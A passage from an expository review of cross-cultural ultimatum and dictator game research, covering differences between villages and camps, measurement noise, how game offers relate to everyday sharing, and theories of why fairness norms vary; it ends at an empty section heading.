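Among nine villages of one Amazonian people, the highest and lowest average offers were 23 percentage points apart. With so few proposers in each village, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 11 points, so a good part of the difference is probably real. The 15 societies of the second round differed about as much, with averages from 26% to 47%.

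The choice of village can therefore change how generous a whole people appears. Tsimane offers in the dictator game averaged 32% in the first round, 26% in the second and 41% across these nine villages. A fieldworker who had visited only Chacal would have reported that the Tsimane, who buy very little of their food, were the most generous society in the project. Procedure may explain some of the higher overall average, since Gurven and colleagues served food and showed films while people waited, and Sosis had found that players who shared a pizza trusted each other more. But Gurven's team did this in every village, so it can't easily explain why Jerusalem and Chacal differed.

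Village membership explained 10% of the variance in offers. Adding age, sex, schooling, Spanish, crop sales, trips to town and several other characteristics raised the total to 13%, and the village differences remained. Neither distance from the market town nor village population predicted offers. People in villages that dealt often with loggers gave about seven points less, which suggests that contact with outside business doesn't always make people more generous.

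This result counts against the idea that markets teach fairness, but the test was limited because all nine villages were fairly close to one town and distance is an indirect measure of how much people trade. Among the Orma of Kenya, by contrast, Ensminger found that market integration explained much of the variation in ultimatum offers between communities.

Villagers had some idea of how their neighbours would play. In six villages, their guesses matched offers in their own village better than offers in most of the others. In eight of the nine villages, they expected less than people actually gave. Opinions about the correct offer varied more between villages than the offers did, and village membership explained 21% of the variance in opinions. But controlling for each proposer's own opinion about fairness did not weaken the differences between villages in actual offers.

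Proposers then played a second dictator game, knowing that the experimenters would announce everyone's name and offer afterwards. The average offer rose by only four percentage points, to 45%, and offers were as scattered as before. If each village had a firm rule, publicity should have drawn offers together. Low offers disappointed people, but they rarely voiced disapproval.

Gurven and colleagues conclude that villages differ more in what people expect of one another than in stable norms of fairness. They suggest that the games may have measured the temporary "moods" of small groups. Tsimane families produce most of their own food, chiefs have little authority, and four in ten players had not always lived in their village. Under these conditions, a quarrel or a successful joint project might change how people treat each other for a season. But villages also differ outside the games. In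 a separate study of gifts and shared labour in 37 Tsimane communities, the village explained 21% of the variation and individual characteristics explained 8%.

### Camps and neighbouring peoples

Among the Hadza, people in larger camps offered more. Proposers in the big camp that Frank Marlowe visited in the first round offered 40% on average in the ultimatum game, compared with 27% in the small camps. Responders in the big camp refused four of the five offers at or below 20% of the stake, while those in the small camps refused five of 16. Proposers in the big camp may have offered more because they faced a higher risk of refusal, but camp size also predicted offers in the dictator game, where recipients cannot refuse. The relationship held when Marlowe controlled for the number of siblings and children a player had in camp. Because there was only one big camp, though, anything unusual about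 its residents could look like an effect of size.

Other games suggest that foraging camps can differ greatly. In *Social networks and cooperation in hunter-gatherers*, Hadza donations in public goods games varied a lot between camps but little within them. In another game, 290 Agta foragers from 18 camps in the Philippines decided how much rice to keep or give away. The average share kept ranged from 27% in the most generous camp to 100% in the least generous, where everyone kept all of it. According to *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*, differences between camps accounted for 43% of the variance, far more than differences between villages or societies did in the dictator games.

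The Agta gave more in camps whose membership changed less. The model predicts a gap of 68 points between a camp with no turnover and one with complete turnover, although the data on membership cover only 11 camps. People who expect to live together for years have good reason to share, so giving could differ between camps even if people in all of them learn the same norms.

Comparing neighboring peoples can show how customs affect offers, since neighbors share a landscape and often a market but grew up with different customs. In the clearest case, Achuar and Quichua players in Ecuador were mixed in one pool. Achuar proposers offered 43% and Quichua proposers 25%, although both faced the same responders. The groups had only 14 and 15 proposers.

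In 2003, Brian Paciotti and Craig Hadley reported sharp differences in ultimatum play between neighbouring ethnic groups in south-western Tanzania. But the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, who speak different languages in villages 1.5 kilometres apart, did not differ significantly in their offers, and the Torguud and Kazakhs of Mongolia played almost identically. Members of the same ethnic group can also play differently. Sangu farmers and herders made nearly the same average offer, but the farmers refused five of 20 offers and the herders one of 20.

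### Age, sex, wealth and schooling

Personal circumstances rarely explain much of the individual variation that culture leaves unexplained. In the first round, Henrich and colleagues found that sex, age, schooling and wealth relative to one's neighbours did not predict offers once they allowed for differences between groups. In the second round, income, wealth and schooling did not predict dictator offers either. Studies of students have found no difference between men's and women's offers, though women refuse offers slightly less often.

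Some effects appear within single societies, but they seldom recur. In the private Tsimane game, men gave about eight points more than women, married people gave nine points less than single people, and the best Spanish speakers gave 17 points less than those who spoke none. When offers were public, only age and an urgent need to buy something had clearly significant effects, and people with such a need gave more. Among the Machiguenga, better Spanish tended to go with more cash cropping and higher offers, the reverse of the Tsimane pattern. In Fiji, how closely players were related to the rest of the village did not predict how they played in any of three games.

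Researchers often pool all the societies and look for one effect, which can hide effects that differ between societies. If schooling raised offers in one place and lowered them in another, the two would cancel out. Henrich and colleagues acknowledge this, so their result shows only that no measured characteristic has the same effect everywhere. Age has a more consistent effect among children and young adults, at least in the societies where researchers have tested them. Younger children behave more selfishly, and people become more fair-minded until about the age of 22.

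### How much is noise?

Some of the variation between neighbours may have no lasting cause. A player might act on a whim, misunderstand a rule or feel annoyed after a long wait. The Tsimane study gives a rough measure of this, because proposers made a private and a public offer within a few hours. The correlation between the two offers ranged from 0.42 to 0.61 in seven villages, and there was no significant relationship in the other two.

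If both games measured the same thing, a correlation of about 0.5 would mean that half of the variance among villagers came from differences that lasted through the afternoon. This estimate is approximate because the change from private to public offers probably lowered the correlation, while a wish to seem consistent may have raised it. Even less may persist over longer periods. In another Tsimane village, many people played the dictator game twice, two years apart, and their earlier offers did not significantly predict their later ones.

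Noise makes differences between groups look less important than they are. Suppose that villages account for 10% of the variance and that half of the remaining 90% is temporary. Villages then account for 10 of the 55 percentage points of stable variance, or 18%. The same correction would raise the shares for societies, though nobody has measured the noise in most of them.

In *More Fair Play in an Ultimatum Game after Resettlement in Zimbabwe*, Kohler (2013) modelled how people play, allowing for mistakes by the players. The data came from the first-round games that Abigail Barr ran in 1999, with 117 pairs in six traditional villages and 14 villages that a land reform had created in 1982. Most settlers had moved as separate households and lived among non-relatives. Settlers offered 45% of the stake on average, compared with 41% in the traditional villages.

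In Kohler's model, players care about money and equality but sometimes choose wrongly, and the worse a mistake would be for them, the less likely they are to make it. A responder who barely prefers taking 20% to refusing it will refuse nearly half the time, while one offered half will almost never refuse by mistake. Kohler fitted the model to offers and refusals together to estimate separately how much people valued equality and how prone they were to error. Settlers valued equality significantly more than the other group did, and the two groups made mistakes about equally often.

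Barr had instead interpreted the same games as a sign that settlers were more cautious because they were less certain how their neighbours would respond. The raw offers fit both interpretations. When Kohler divided the villages into three regions, the differences that were significant in the model were not significant in the raw figures, and vice versa, so the conclusion depends heavily on how a researcher treats noise. Families who were more fair-minded may also have been more willing to join the land reform.

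Answers that look like misunderstandings of the game in a table of results sometimes have another explanation. According to Yan and colleagues, the Derung farmer who would take 40% of a harvest but refused 50% had only ever farmed cash crops jointly, and so may never have followed the village's custom for dividing a harvest. The one responder who refused a split by labour had only recently begun making such decisions.

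### Who shares a fairness norm?

Average offers alone can't show which group a norm belongs to. Two villages may make different offers because one is richer or more settled, and two ethnic groups may make similar offers while following different rules. If a norm depends on what people expect of each other, researchers need to find the group whose members agree about those expectations.

By this standard, the Tsimane have no clear norm for sharing a windfall with an anonymous partner, either as a people or in most of their villages. In Chacal, people considered 63% the correct share to give, expected 38% and gave 51%. In La Cruz, people gave half but considered a third correct. People in both villages seem to have been unsure what the situation required. The Gusii of Kenya, who played uniformly, are more likely to share a rule.

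The group that shares a fairness norm may also depend on what is being divided. A village can have a precise custom for dividing rice that several households grew together, but none for dividing a stranger's money. Someone might follow a rule about meat that everyone in camp recognises, a rule about harvests that only the village knows, and a personal view about money. Their offer to an anonymous partner in a cash game would then depend on which of these they thought of, and neighbours who agreed completely about meat could still make very different offers.

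## Play in the games compared with everyday sharing

If players decide what to offer by comparing the game to a familiar situation, their offers should be related to how they share in everyday life. But everyday sharing is mostly between people who know each other, and it usually involves labour or food that somebody has worked for. In an ultimatum or dictator game, people make one decision about a researcher's cash and never learn who the other player was.

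Researchers have repeatedly shown that a game's results don't carry over reliably from one population or setting to another. A separate question is whether the same people behave alike inside and outside a game, which Naar (2020), in *Gaming Anthropology*, calls parallelism. Naar reviewed the tests of parallelism and found no clear consensus.

### Customs that resemble the results

Henrich and colleagues noticed several resemblances between play in the first fifteen societies and local customs. When a whaling crew in Lamalera brings in a large catch, a designated person cuts it into fixed parts for the harpooner, the crew, the sailmaker and others, including villagers who took no part in the hunt. In the ultimatum game, 63% of Lamalera proposers offered exactly half and most of the rest offered more. The stake was worth ten days' wages, so dividing it may have felt to proposers like dividing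 a large catch.

Aché hunters in Paraguay give up their own share of an animal they have killed, and the other households divide it equally. A successful hunter often leaves the animal outside camp for someone else to find, so as not to seem boastful. Aché proposers were generous too. Most offered 40% or 50%, and another 16% offered more than half.

The Hadza of Tanzania also share meat widely, but they complain about it. Hunters sometimes wait outside camp until dark so they can smuggle meat into their own shelters, and people share largely because they fear gossip and ostracism. Henrich and colleagues see the same reluctance in the low offers and frequent rejections of Hadza players.

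When Orma herders in Kenya decide to build a road or a school, their community holds a collection called a *harambee*, to which richer households are expected to give more. Researchers ran a public goods game with 24 Orma men in groups of four. Each man had half a day's wage and could put any part of it into a pot, which the experimenter doubled and divided equally. The players immediately named it "the harambee game". They put in 58% on average, a quarter of them put in everything, and everyone put in something.

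Wealthier men also contributed more, as they would in a real harambee. The Orma didn't see the ultimatum game as similar to a harambee, and wealth didn't predict their offers in it, even though more than twice as many people made offers as had made contributions. This suggests that players had a rule for one kind of situation and applied it only where it seemed to fit. If the games had measured a general tendency to be generous, wealth should have had a similar effect in both.

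The wealth result could still be due to chance. Researchers tested for an effect of wealth in 12 sets of results from different societies and games, and found one only here. If wealth never mattered, 12 independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive nearly half the time (1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46).

The other parallels are weaker because anthropologists looked for them after seeing the offers. The Aché and the Hadza both share meat extensively, yet they played very differently. If Hadza proposers had offered half, anthropologists would have cited their meat sharing as the explanation. Since they offered less, anthropologists cite the hunters who hide meat. Every society has so many customs that a well-informed observer can probably find one to match any result.

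Gurven and Winking (2008), in *Collective Action in Action*, report that in 1999 the people of Cachuela, a Tsimane village in Bolivia, contributed less to a public goods game than any other village. This was surprising because Cachuela was small and close-knit, and its people visited, worked and shared more than those elsewhere. Two years later the village split up after a violent quarrel, and the low contributions then looked like an early sign of distrust. They may have been, but high contributions would have been just as easy to explain if the village had stayed together. A better test would be to ask someone who knows a society well to predict its offers before seeing them.

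Kim Hill and Michael Gurven tested whether the Aché who share the most food in daily life also give the most in the games. They found no relationship between food sharing and either ultimatum offers or public goods contributions, even in a version where others could learn who had given what. People could still be following the same rule in both settings, because if everybody follows it equally well, they won't differ enough for a correlation to appear.

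### Tsimane offers and Tsimane behaviour

Gurven and Winking made the most detailed comparison of game play with everyday sharing. In Cosincho, a Tsimane village of about 215 people, 38 villagers made dictator offers and 36 made ultimatum offers over two days in late 2002. Fieldworkers also observed families in the village in three-hour blocks spread over a year, recording every half hour what they were doing. These records showed who ate the food each person produced, who served and who drank home-brewed beer, and how people spent their time.

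The research team also recorded who helped dig a well. Villagers had complained that muddy river water made them ill, so the team bought concrete and the chief asked all 41 eligible men to help. Nineteen helped on at least one of the nine working days.

These are the relationships between everyday behaviour and offers. The figures are correlations where Gurven and Winking report them, and otherwise only p-values:

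| Everyday behaviour | People compared | Dictator offer | Ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days spent digging the well | 18 | −0.21 (p = 0.40) | 0.14 (p = 0.59) |
| Share of own food eaten by people outside the immediate family | 14 | p = 0.33 | higher offers (p = 0.04) |
| Beer served to visitors | 34 or 35 | p = 0.20 | p = 0.74 |
| Drinking other households' beer | 34 or 35 | −0.33 (p = 0.06) | −0.19 (p = 0.29) |
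| Time spent visiting | 34 or 35 | p = 0.69 | p = 0.64 |
| Average number of companions outside the family | 34 or 35 | p = 0.62 | p = 0.24 |

Gurven and Winking ran 20 tests of whether play in the games was related to everyday sharing, including tests of responders' minimum acceptable offers. Two were significant at the 10% level. People who shared more food made higher ultimatum offers, and people who drank more of their neighbours' beer gave less in the dictator game. Chance alone would produce two such results in 20 tests on average, and neither survived a correction for the number of tests.

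The result was no better in Fátima, a larger village. People there played the third-party punishment game, and a week later a visiting priest asked everyone to contribute to a village feast. Adults from 34 households ate at the feast, but only ten households brought food or helped. Among 23 proposers, the correlation between helping and offers in the game was 0.09.

The samples are small, but 20 tests together provide more evidence than one. Gurven and Winking calculated that about 13 of the tests should have been significant if the true correlations had all been 0.4, and about five if they had all been 0.2. The results therefore make a strong relationship unlikely, but a weak one is still possible.

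These results may also be consistent with a moderate correlation between game play and everyday sharing, because noise in both measures makes a correlation look smaller. The private and public offers that Tsimane villagers made on the same afternoon correlated at only about 0.5. If a record of someone's daily sharing is equally noisy, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as about 0.2. Gurven and Winking accept that people may need to play several times, or in several games, before researchers can say much about any one person.

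The everyday behaviours were also barely correlated with each other. Gurven and Winking compared 15 pairs and found only one significant correlation: men who worked more on the well came from households that served more beer. People who served more beer were no more likely than others to share food. By contrast, people who offered more in the dictator game also tended to offer more in the ultimatum game.

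Gurven and Winking conclude that circumstances affect generosity more than personality does. For example, none of the 14 men who lived beside the main river worked on the well, which was at least a 20-minute walk from their homes. Where a man lived helped predict whether he would dig, but his dictator offer did not. Games could not measure a general trait of generosity among the Tsimane if they have no such trait.

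Gurven and Winking still think games can reflect what a group values. The Tsimane as a people avoid confrontation, and they rarely rejected offers or punished anyone in the games. This comparison has the same weakness as those with whale hunting and the harambee, because the researchers made it after seeing the results.

### Where the game money went

In 2004 the anthropologist Polly Wiessner ran the ultimatum and dictator games among the Ju/'hoansi of Namibia, who have a long tradition of sharing meat, and then watched what players did with their winnings. She published the results in 2009, and Peaceful Societies, a website of the University of North Carolina at Greensboro, describes them. People in three villages divided $10 with an unnamed partner from their own community. They insisted on changing the dictator game to require everyone to give at least $1, because otherwise it wouldn't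 be a game of giving.

Players gave little in the dictator game and even less in the ultimatum game that followed. Some who offered $4 or $5 in the first game offered less in the second, and nobody offered more than half in either. When players in one village discussed the games, they said everyone should be content with a dollar or two, since nobody knew who had given what. One added that there was no point in giving much when the money might go to someone stingy.

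Over the next few days, some of them took their own winnings and other people's to a nearby town to buy food. They pooled the food, cooked it and shared the meals equally, though they had contributed different amounts. They left out one group of villagers, who had recently failed to share a goat properly, and criticised them loudly enough to be heard. The two sides fought the next day, and the excluded group moved away.

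In the abstract in Cognition and Culture's *Do economic games tell us something about real behaviours?*, Wiessner describes the players as stingy and unwilling to punish in the games, but generous and willing to punish in everyday life. An observer who had seen only how evenly they shared the meal would have expected offers close to half.

Wiessner followed one set of events and didn't measure how much each person gave away in daily life, so we can't tell whether individuals who offered more in the games also shared more. The players were also hungry because their welfare payments had not arrived, which may have lowered both their offers and their willingness to refuse money. But hunger didn't stop them from sharing the food, which they did where others could see them and could criticise or exclude them. Nobody could do this in the games, and the players kept most of the money.

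### Harvests in Dizhengdang

The study of harvest division in Dizhengdang, the Derung village in Yunnan, avoids some of these problems because the game closely resembled something the players already did. In the game, 12 of 21 proposers followed the village custom of equal shares even though their households had supplied more labour. Yan and colleagues also interviewed people from 60 households about real harvests.

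The interviewees described 47 farming partnerships, of which 31 had divided a harvest. The households took equal shares in 20 of the 31, and the true proportion is probably higher because the researchers deliberately looked for exceptions. In 15 of those 20 cases, nobody discussed how to divide the crop. People gave much the same reason for sharing equally in everyday life as in the game, which was that they had always done it that way.

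The game and the harvests matched less well when people departed from the custom of equal division. In ten of the 11 unequal harvests, one household had offered its partner a larger share or insisted that the partner take one. Some people put extra crops into a partner's basket over the partner's objections, or left part of their own share in the field and told the partner to take it. In the game, eight of the nine proposers who didn't offer half kept more than half for themselves.

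This difference may arise because proposers in this version had always supplied more labour, while some of the generous households in real life may have supplied less and thought their partners deserved more. People may also remember dividing their own harvests more generously than they did. But the difference is also what we would expect if villagers follow the custom in private and add some generosity when they know who will receive it.

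The match also depends on the setting the researchers chose. They told players that they were dividing a harvest between households that had farmed together, so the players knew which rule might apply. The result shows that people will follow a familiar rule even when their partner can't identify them, but they might not follow it if a researcher gave them cash and no explanation.

### Knowing the other player

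In Wiessner's study, the food and the company changed as well as the secrecy. Sircar, Turley and colleagues (2018), in *Know your neighbor*, changed only what players knew about each other. In 2010 they ran an ultimatum game with 632 heads of household in 35 villages in eastern Sierra Leone, which had about 220 people each. The stake was about a day's wage. The researchers paired villagers at random and assigned each pair to one of four versions. These are the average offers, adjusted for differences between villages and players:

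| What players knew | Pairs | Average offer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither knew who the other was | 129 | 36% |
| Only the proposer knew who the other was | 60 | 41% |
| Only the responder knew who the other was | 63 | 36% |
| Both knew | 62 | 39% |

Proposers offered about five percentage points more when they learned who the responder was, or nearly four points more without the adjustments. They offered no more when only the responder would learn the proposer's identity, although that is when proposers who mainly wanted to protect their reputations should have offered more. People seem to have been somewhat kinder to a person they could picture.

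The version in which both players knew each other is harder to interpret. The average offer was not significantly different from the average in the fully anonymous game, but it was also not significantly lower than when only the proposer knew who the other player was. Offers also varied more, and five of the experiment's eight refusals came from this version. People may be more willing to refuse an offer from someone they know, but eight refusals are too few to be sure.

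A change of five points is small compared with the differences between societies, so anonymity alone is unlikely to have produced those differences. But when players know each other, they may give more to some neighbours and less to others, which an average can hide. *Preferences and constraints* (Pisor, Gervais and colleagues, 2020), a review that defends the use of games in the field, describes experiments in Fiji that let players treat neighbours differently. Matthew Gervais gave villagers coins and photographs of people from their own community, and let them decide in private whose photographs to put coins on. In other versions, villagers could take coins away from people or pay to reduce what someone received.

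The villagers were more generous and more punitive than people in anonymous games. They wanted to help the weak and punish "moneyheads", and they considered each person's reputation and their own relationship with that person. Compared with people in neighbouring communities who had played anonymous games, they were two to three times as likely to say the game resembled their daily lives. Because their choices remained secret, players were more punitive than Gervais would have expected from watching village life.

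### Secrecy, confusion and the source of the money

Players may not believe that a game is anonymous. Pisor and colleagues point out that in a village, everyone knows that only some people are playing and that a player's partner must be one of them. This makes it hard to interpret experiments in which identifying players has little effect. Tsimane offers rose by only four points when the researchers announced them publicly, and proposers in Sierra Leone offered no more when the responder would learn their names. People may not mind being identified, or those in the private games may have expected to be identified anyway.

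Double-blind games address part of this problem, because an experimenter who doesn't know who gave what can't tell the neighbours. EconPort, an economics teaching website, describes a laboratory version in which proposers and recipients sit in separate rooms and one of the participants acts as a paid monitor. Double-blind play made no difference to what the Orma and the Samburu gave, so fear of a leak doesn't seem to have raised their offers. The Ju/'hoansi may be an exception, since Wiessner suspected that they gave less in the second game because the first had convinced them that nobody would find out.

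Another solution is a game in which players can see that nobody else knows what they did. Pisor and colleagues describe one in which a player silently chooses one of two cups and one of a die's two colours, then rolls the die 30 times alone. If the chosen colour comes up, the player puts a coin in the chosen cup; otherwise, the coin goes in the other cup. One cup might be for the player and the other for someone in a distant village. Honest players would put 15 coins in each cup on average, so researchers can measure favouritism in a group without knowing whether any one person cheated.

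Players who trust that the neighbours won't find out may still want to impress the researcher. Double-blind games also test for this. In the Ju/'hoansi games, Wiessner knew what every player had offered, but the players kept most of the money anyway. They were used to visiting researchers, and Wiessner had told them that it didn't matter how they played.

In *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera*, Buchanan, McMahon and colleagues (2017) reversed the double-blind design by filming shoppers in a mall as they made dictator offers, with their permission to show the footage on the internet. Offers were high compared with those in other experiments, and some people gave everything away, but others kept everything despite being filmed. *Are all dictator game results artifacts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that players may use their offers to show what sort of people they are, perhaps to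 themselves as well as to others. No experimental procedure could remove that last motive, since players always know what they offered.

People can misunderstand any game they learn in half an hour, even when fieldworkers test them before play. Frank Marlowe counted how many practice examples each Hadza player needed. Among men, this count was unrelated to offers or refusals. Women who needed fewer examples offered more, but camp size also predicted women's offers, so it isn't clear that better understanding led to the higher offers.

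Schooling provides a rough check on whether confusion generally lowered offers. People with less schooling should find the rules and arithmetic harder, so if confusion lowered offers, they should have offered less. Schooling didn't predict offers among the Sangu, Orma, Mapuche, Au or Gnau, and among the Tsimane the less educated offered slightly more.

The source of the money may matter more than the rules of the game. Players haven't worked for the money, while somebody had to work for most of what people share at home. Gurven and Winking cite a 2002 experiment by Todd Cherry and colleagues in which proposers who had earned the stake gave very little in the dictator game. The Dizhengdang game shows a milder effect in a village. When both households had supplied two workers, 88% of proposers offered half, compared with 57% when the proposer's household had supplied twice as much labour. The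 labour was imaginary and the groups were small, but people seem to have taken some account of who had earned the rice.

Players in these games divide a windfall, and whether that makes the games misleading depends on what kind of everyday sharing researchers compare them with. A windfall is a better model for sharing a whale, which arrives rarely and all at once, than for sharing food from a garden that a family has weeded for months. The Ju/'hoansi kept their windfall as cash in a secret game, then shared it as food at a public meal, so the fact that it was unearned can't explain both decisions.

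The description of a game can also change how people play. Henrich and colleagues cite experiments in which students contributed less to a common pot when the researchers presented it as an investment than when they presented it as a social event, although the payoffs were the same. Such effects can differ between cultures. In one public goods experiment, less anonymity made Chinese students, especially those from the mainland, cooperate much more, but had no effect on Canadians.

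Researchers often describe a game as neutrally as they can, which leaves players to work out what it is about. When Gurven interviewed Tsimane players afterwards, some compared the games to various situations in daily life, but many said the games hadn't reminded them of anything. Two people who made the same offer might have had different situations in mind.

A researcher can instead design the game around the behaviour being studied. Naar imagines a dictator game about gifts to a local school, in which a teacher runs the game in a classroom and parents can give time as well as money. This game would probably predict real gifts to the school better than a standard game does, but it would be much less useful for comparing those parents with Hadza foragers.

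### Rules for people outside lasting relationships

The researchers who ran the cross-cultural project hold that cash and anonymity prompt people to follow local rules for dealings outside lasting relationships, which would answer much of this criticism. Pisor and colleagues argue similarly that people share in daily life partly because a relative asks or a neighbour would be angry, and that an observer can't easily see what they would do without that pressure. An anonymous game removes some of it.

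On this view, the Tsimane results don't count against the games, because the games aren't meant to predict behaviour such as digging a well with neighbours. The Ju/'hoansi results even support this view. The players had strict rules for sharing meat with people they could see, but told Wiessner that those rules had little force when nobody knew who had given what.

If this defence is accepted, claims about which societies are more "prosocial", a word researchers use for any behaviour that benefits others, need to specify whom people are dealing with. The Ju/'hoansi would look selfish if judged by anonymous games, even though they share food with their neighbours.

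It is also doubtful that the games recreate the situations in which people normally share. The unnamed partner usually comes from the player's own village, so players may apply a rule for neighbours, a rule for strangers, or neither. Anne Pisor and Gurven instead showed Tsimane players photographs of real strangers and told them the strangers' names and ethnic groups. Players were 60% less likely to give a coin to someone from a group they thought had good access to markets, and many said they preferred to give to people in greater need. Their idea of a fair gift to a stranger therefore depended partly on who the stranger was, which an anonymous game conceals.

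Researchers also need to say what the games should predict before they can test whether they do. Pirla, in *Searching for the External Validity of SPGs*, has been reviewing articles in five leading economics journals and surveying experimental economists to find out which real settings they expect such games to represent. For anonymous games in villages, the obvious test would be to compare people's offers with how they treat outsiders they meet, but Pisor and colleagues note that in some places these meetings are so rare that a fieldworker may not see one in a whole season.

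## Theories of why fairness norms differ

If people bring everyday habits into the games, a theory of why societies differ has to explain where those habits come from and why they vary. Researchers have proposed four main explanations. People may learn rules that spread through their group, misapply instincts that evolved for dealing with relatives and regular partners, adjust individually to local conditions, or share one underlying sense of fairness whose details depend on local history. A model of trial-and-error learning helps with all four by showing how people can keep refusing money they would be better off taking.

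### How refusals survive trial and error

Gale and colleagues explain their simulations with a simplified ultimatum game. The proposer makes either a high offer, which gives both players two coins, or a low one, which gives the proposer three and the responder one. Responders always accept the high offer but may refuse the low one, in which case both players get nothing.

Let *x* be the share of proposers who make the high offer and *y* the share of responders who would accept the low one. A high offer earns the proposer 2 coins and a low offer earns 3*y* on average, so the high offer pays better when fewer than two-thirds of responders would accept the low one. A responder who refuses low offers loses one coin each time they receive a low offer, or 1 − *x* coins per game on average.

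People who are dissatisfied with their earnings copy someone else, so a strategy spreads faster the more it earns compared with the alternative:

rate of change of *x* = *x*(1 − *x*)(2 − 3*y*)

rate of change of *y* = *y*(1 − *y*)(1 − *x*)

Refusing a low offer earns a responder nothing, so responders gradually learn to accept low offers, but they learn very slowly when such offers are rare. Suppose that half of responders would refuse a low offer and 99% of proposers make high ones. A proposer who makes low offers earns an average of 1.5 coins per game instead of 2, while a responder who refuses them loses an average of only a hundredth of a coin per game. Proposers therefore stop making low offers long before most responders have learned to accept them.

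A few low offers would keep turning up because people make mistakes. Gale and colleagues model this by adding a small fraction of players who confuse the game with some other situation and choose at random. Responders learn to accept low offers when proposers make them by mistake. Responders' own mistakes move them back towards an even mix of accepting and refusing, and proposers earn more from high offers when they face that mix. If mistakes are rare overall but responders make them more than about 5.8 times as often as proposers, high offers can last indefinitely. If responders make them ten times as often, the model settles with nearly all proposers making high offers and about 53% of responders willing to accept low ones. Gale and colleagues expect responders to be more careless because their mistakes cost them less.

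The equations have another stable outcome, in which proposers make low offers and responders accept them, so the convention a population reaches depends on where it starts. In simulations of the full game, with 40 units to divide, two populations learn by the same rules, and every proposer begins by offering 20 units. Only the responders' initial demands differ. Responders in one population begin by refusing anything below 4 units, and those in the other refuse anything below 10. Offers then fall to 4 units (10%) in the first population and 10 units (25%) in the second.

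The model doesn't reproduce the size of real offers. When mistaken players choose evenly among all possible offers, the final offer never exceeds 25%, but most populations in the cross-cultural project offered considerably more. Gale and colleagues attach little importance to the exact figure, which depends on the kinds of mistakes people make. They also expect the norms people bring from everyday bargaining to favour responders more, because responders usually have more power there. These norms matter in the field experiments because most people played each game only once and couldn't learn by trial and error. To predict offers in a particular society, the model would need a description of how people there usually bargain.

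### Cultural evolution

Henrich, Boyd and their colleagues think that groups settle on different stable rules and that people learn the rules of their own group. In this theory, people inherit the ability to learn from others genetically, but the rules themselves evolve culturally. Rules that help a group cooperate spread when the group grows or its neighbours copy them.

People also come to care about the rules for their own sake. A 2012 reply to Lamba and Mace, quoted in the blog post *Behavior Changes Along With Conditions* (2015), gives marriage as an example. People in some societies learn to expect one wife per man and also come to feel that sex outside marriage is wrong. A fairness norm that people absorbed in this way would influence even their dictator offers.

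The theory predicts that offers will differ between cultural groups even when the groups live under the same conditions, as they did between the Achuar and the Quichua. It does not explain as well the large variation between neighbours and between villages of one people, such as the Tsimane. People can follow a shared rule imperfectly, but the rule explains less of their behaviour as the differences between them grow.

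Deb (2025), in *The Psychology of Inequality*, raises two further problems. One comes from a review, written with Christophe Heintz, that compares evolutionary theories of fairness with how couples divide housework. In a 2012 international survey, women did 71% of the housework on average. In an earlier round, about 45% of women considered their household's division fair. If markets spread a general norm of equal division, couples in market societies should share housework more equally than this. Deb and Heintz suggest that people have separate norms for housework and for commercial dealings. This is reasonable, since the Orma also applied a rule about wealth in one game but not in another. However, allowing separate norms makes the market theory harder to test.

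The other problem is Henrich and colleagues' assumption that people once cooperated mainly with relatives and long-term partners, and needed new norms when they began dealing with strangers. Deb cites research on present-day foragers showing that most people in a camp are not genetically related, and that relatedness is higher in farming societies. Foragers can also have formal rules for dividing meat. Among the Aka of central Africa, those who kill an animal, those who own the weapons and those who butcher the carcass each receive particular parts of it.

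Norms for sharing with non-relatives therefore probably existed long before markets. However, unrelated people in the same camp still know each other and will meet again, so norms for dealing with anonymous partners could have developed later, as Henrich and colleagues propose.

### Instincts applied in the wrong setting

Another possibility is that people treat an anonymous, one-off game as if they were dealing with a relative or someone they will meet again. Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, compares such mistakes to the behaviour of a young jackdaw that had no experience of water. When the zoologist Konrad Lorenz put it on a marble-topped table, it went through all the motions of bathing. Refusing a low offer may similarly be useful among neighbours but out of place in an anonymous game.

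Shared instincts alone can't explain why populations differ so widely, or why people in small communities tended to offer less than townspeople. Defenders of the theory could reply that people also misapply local habits, much as Gale and colleagues suggest. That would make the theory fit better, but the local habits would then explain the differences.

Deb's evidence about foragers also weakens the version of the theory that relies on kinship. If our ancestors often lived with non-relatives, evolution would have favoured people who could tell them from kin. This objection does not apply to the version based on repeated dealings, because foragers who live together deal with each other repeatedly whether or not they are related.

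Deb and Heintz also review a related theory, that a sense of fairness evolved because people could choose their partners. Someone who took too much would lose partners to fairer people. In simulations by André, Baumard and colleagues, responders who did badly became scarce, which put the remaining ones in demand and improved their terms until offers settled at half.

The theory predicts that people who contribute different amounts will get shares in proportion to what they put in. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* proposes this prediction as a test of rival theories, most of which explain only equal shares between people in equal positions. Experiments with students partly support the prediction, because players moved away from equal splits when one of them had paid more for a role or earned it. But in the Derung harvest game, many proposers who preferred a split by labour, as the theory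 predicts, still followed the village custom. So people may share a sense of what others deserve and still divide things differently.

### Adjustment to local conditions

Lamba and Mace attribute at least some of the variation to ecology and demography. On this view, people can adjust how much they share without a shared rule, by responding to their own circumstances, such as how many relatives live nearby, how long neighbours stay and how uncertain the food supply is. If so, behaviour should vary within a culture when its members live in different environments, and people from different cultures should behave alike under the same conditions.

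The differences among the Pahari Korwa villages and the greater generosity of stable Agta camps fit this explanation. The Achuar and Quichua result does not, but 29 proposers are too few to rule the explanation out. Henrich and colleagues also found no individual characteristics that consistently predicted play, which is surprising if people were adjusting to their own circumstances. Researchers may have measured the wrong characteristics, since a villager's wealth is a poor guide to how likely that person's neighbours are to move away.

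Fairness norms could also differ because populations differ in who deals with whom. Mosleh and Heydari (2017), in *Fair Topologies*, simulated the ultimatum game on 26 artificial social networks, running each from 1,024 random starting points. Players dealt only with their network neighbours and tended to copy those who earned more. Average offers ended up higher in networks made up of tight clusters, where generous players could prosper among themselves before their strategy spread, and lower in networks where each person dealt with many others.

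Everyone in these simulations learned by the same rule, so differences in who met whom were enough to produce different offers. The researchers think such differences could explain much of the variation between real societies, but artificial networks can show only that this explanation is possible. The lower offers in densely connected networks also seem hard to reconcile with the higher offers in market-integrated communities, where people presumably deal with more partners.

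Differences between villages can't settle the dispute between this explanation and cultural evolution, since people who share a norm may behave differently under different conditions. In the longer version of their reply, Henrich and colleagues say that Lamba and Mace's work extends their own. The remaining disagreement is whether people have learned a rule from others that influences them even when their own circumstances would lead them to act differently.

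### Binmore's shared structure

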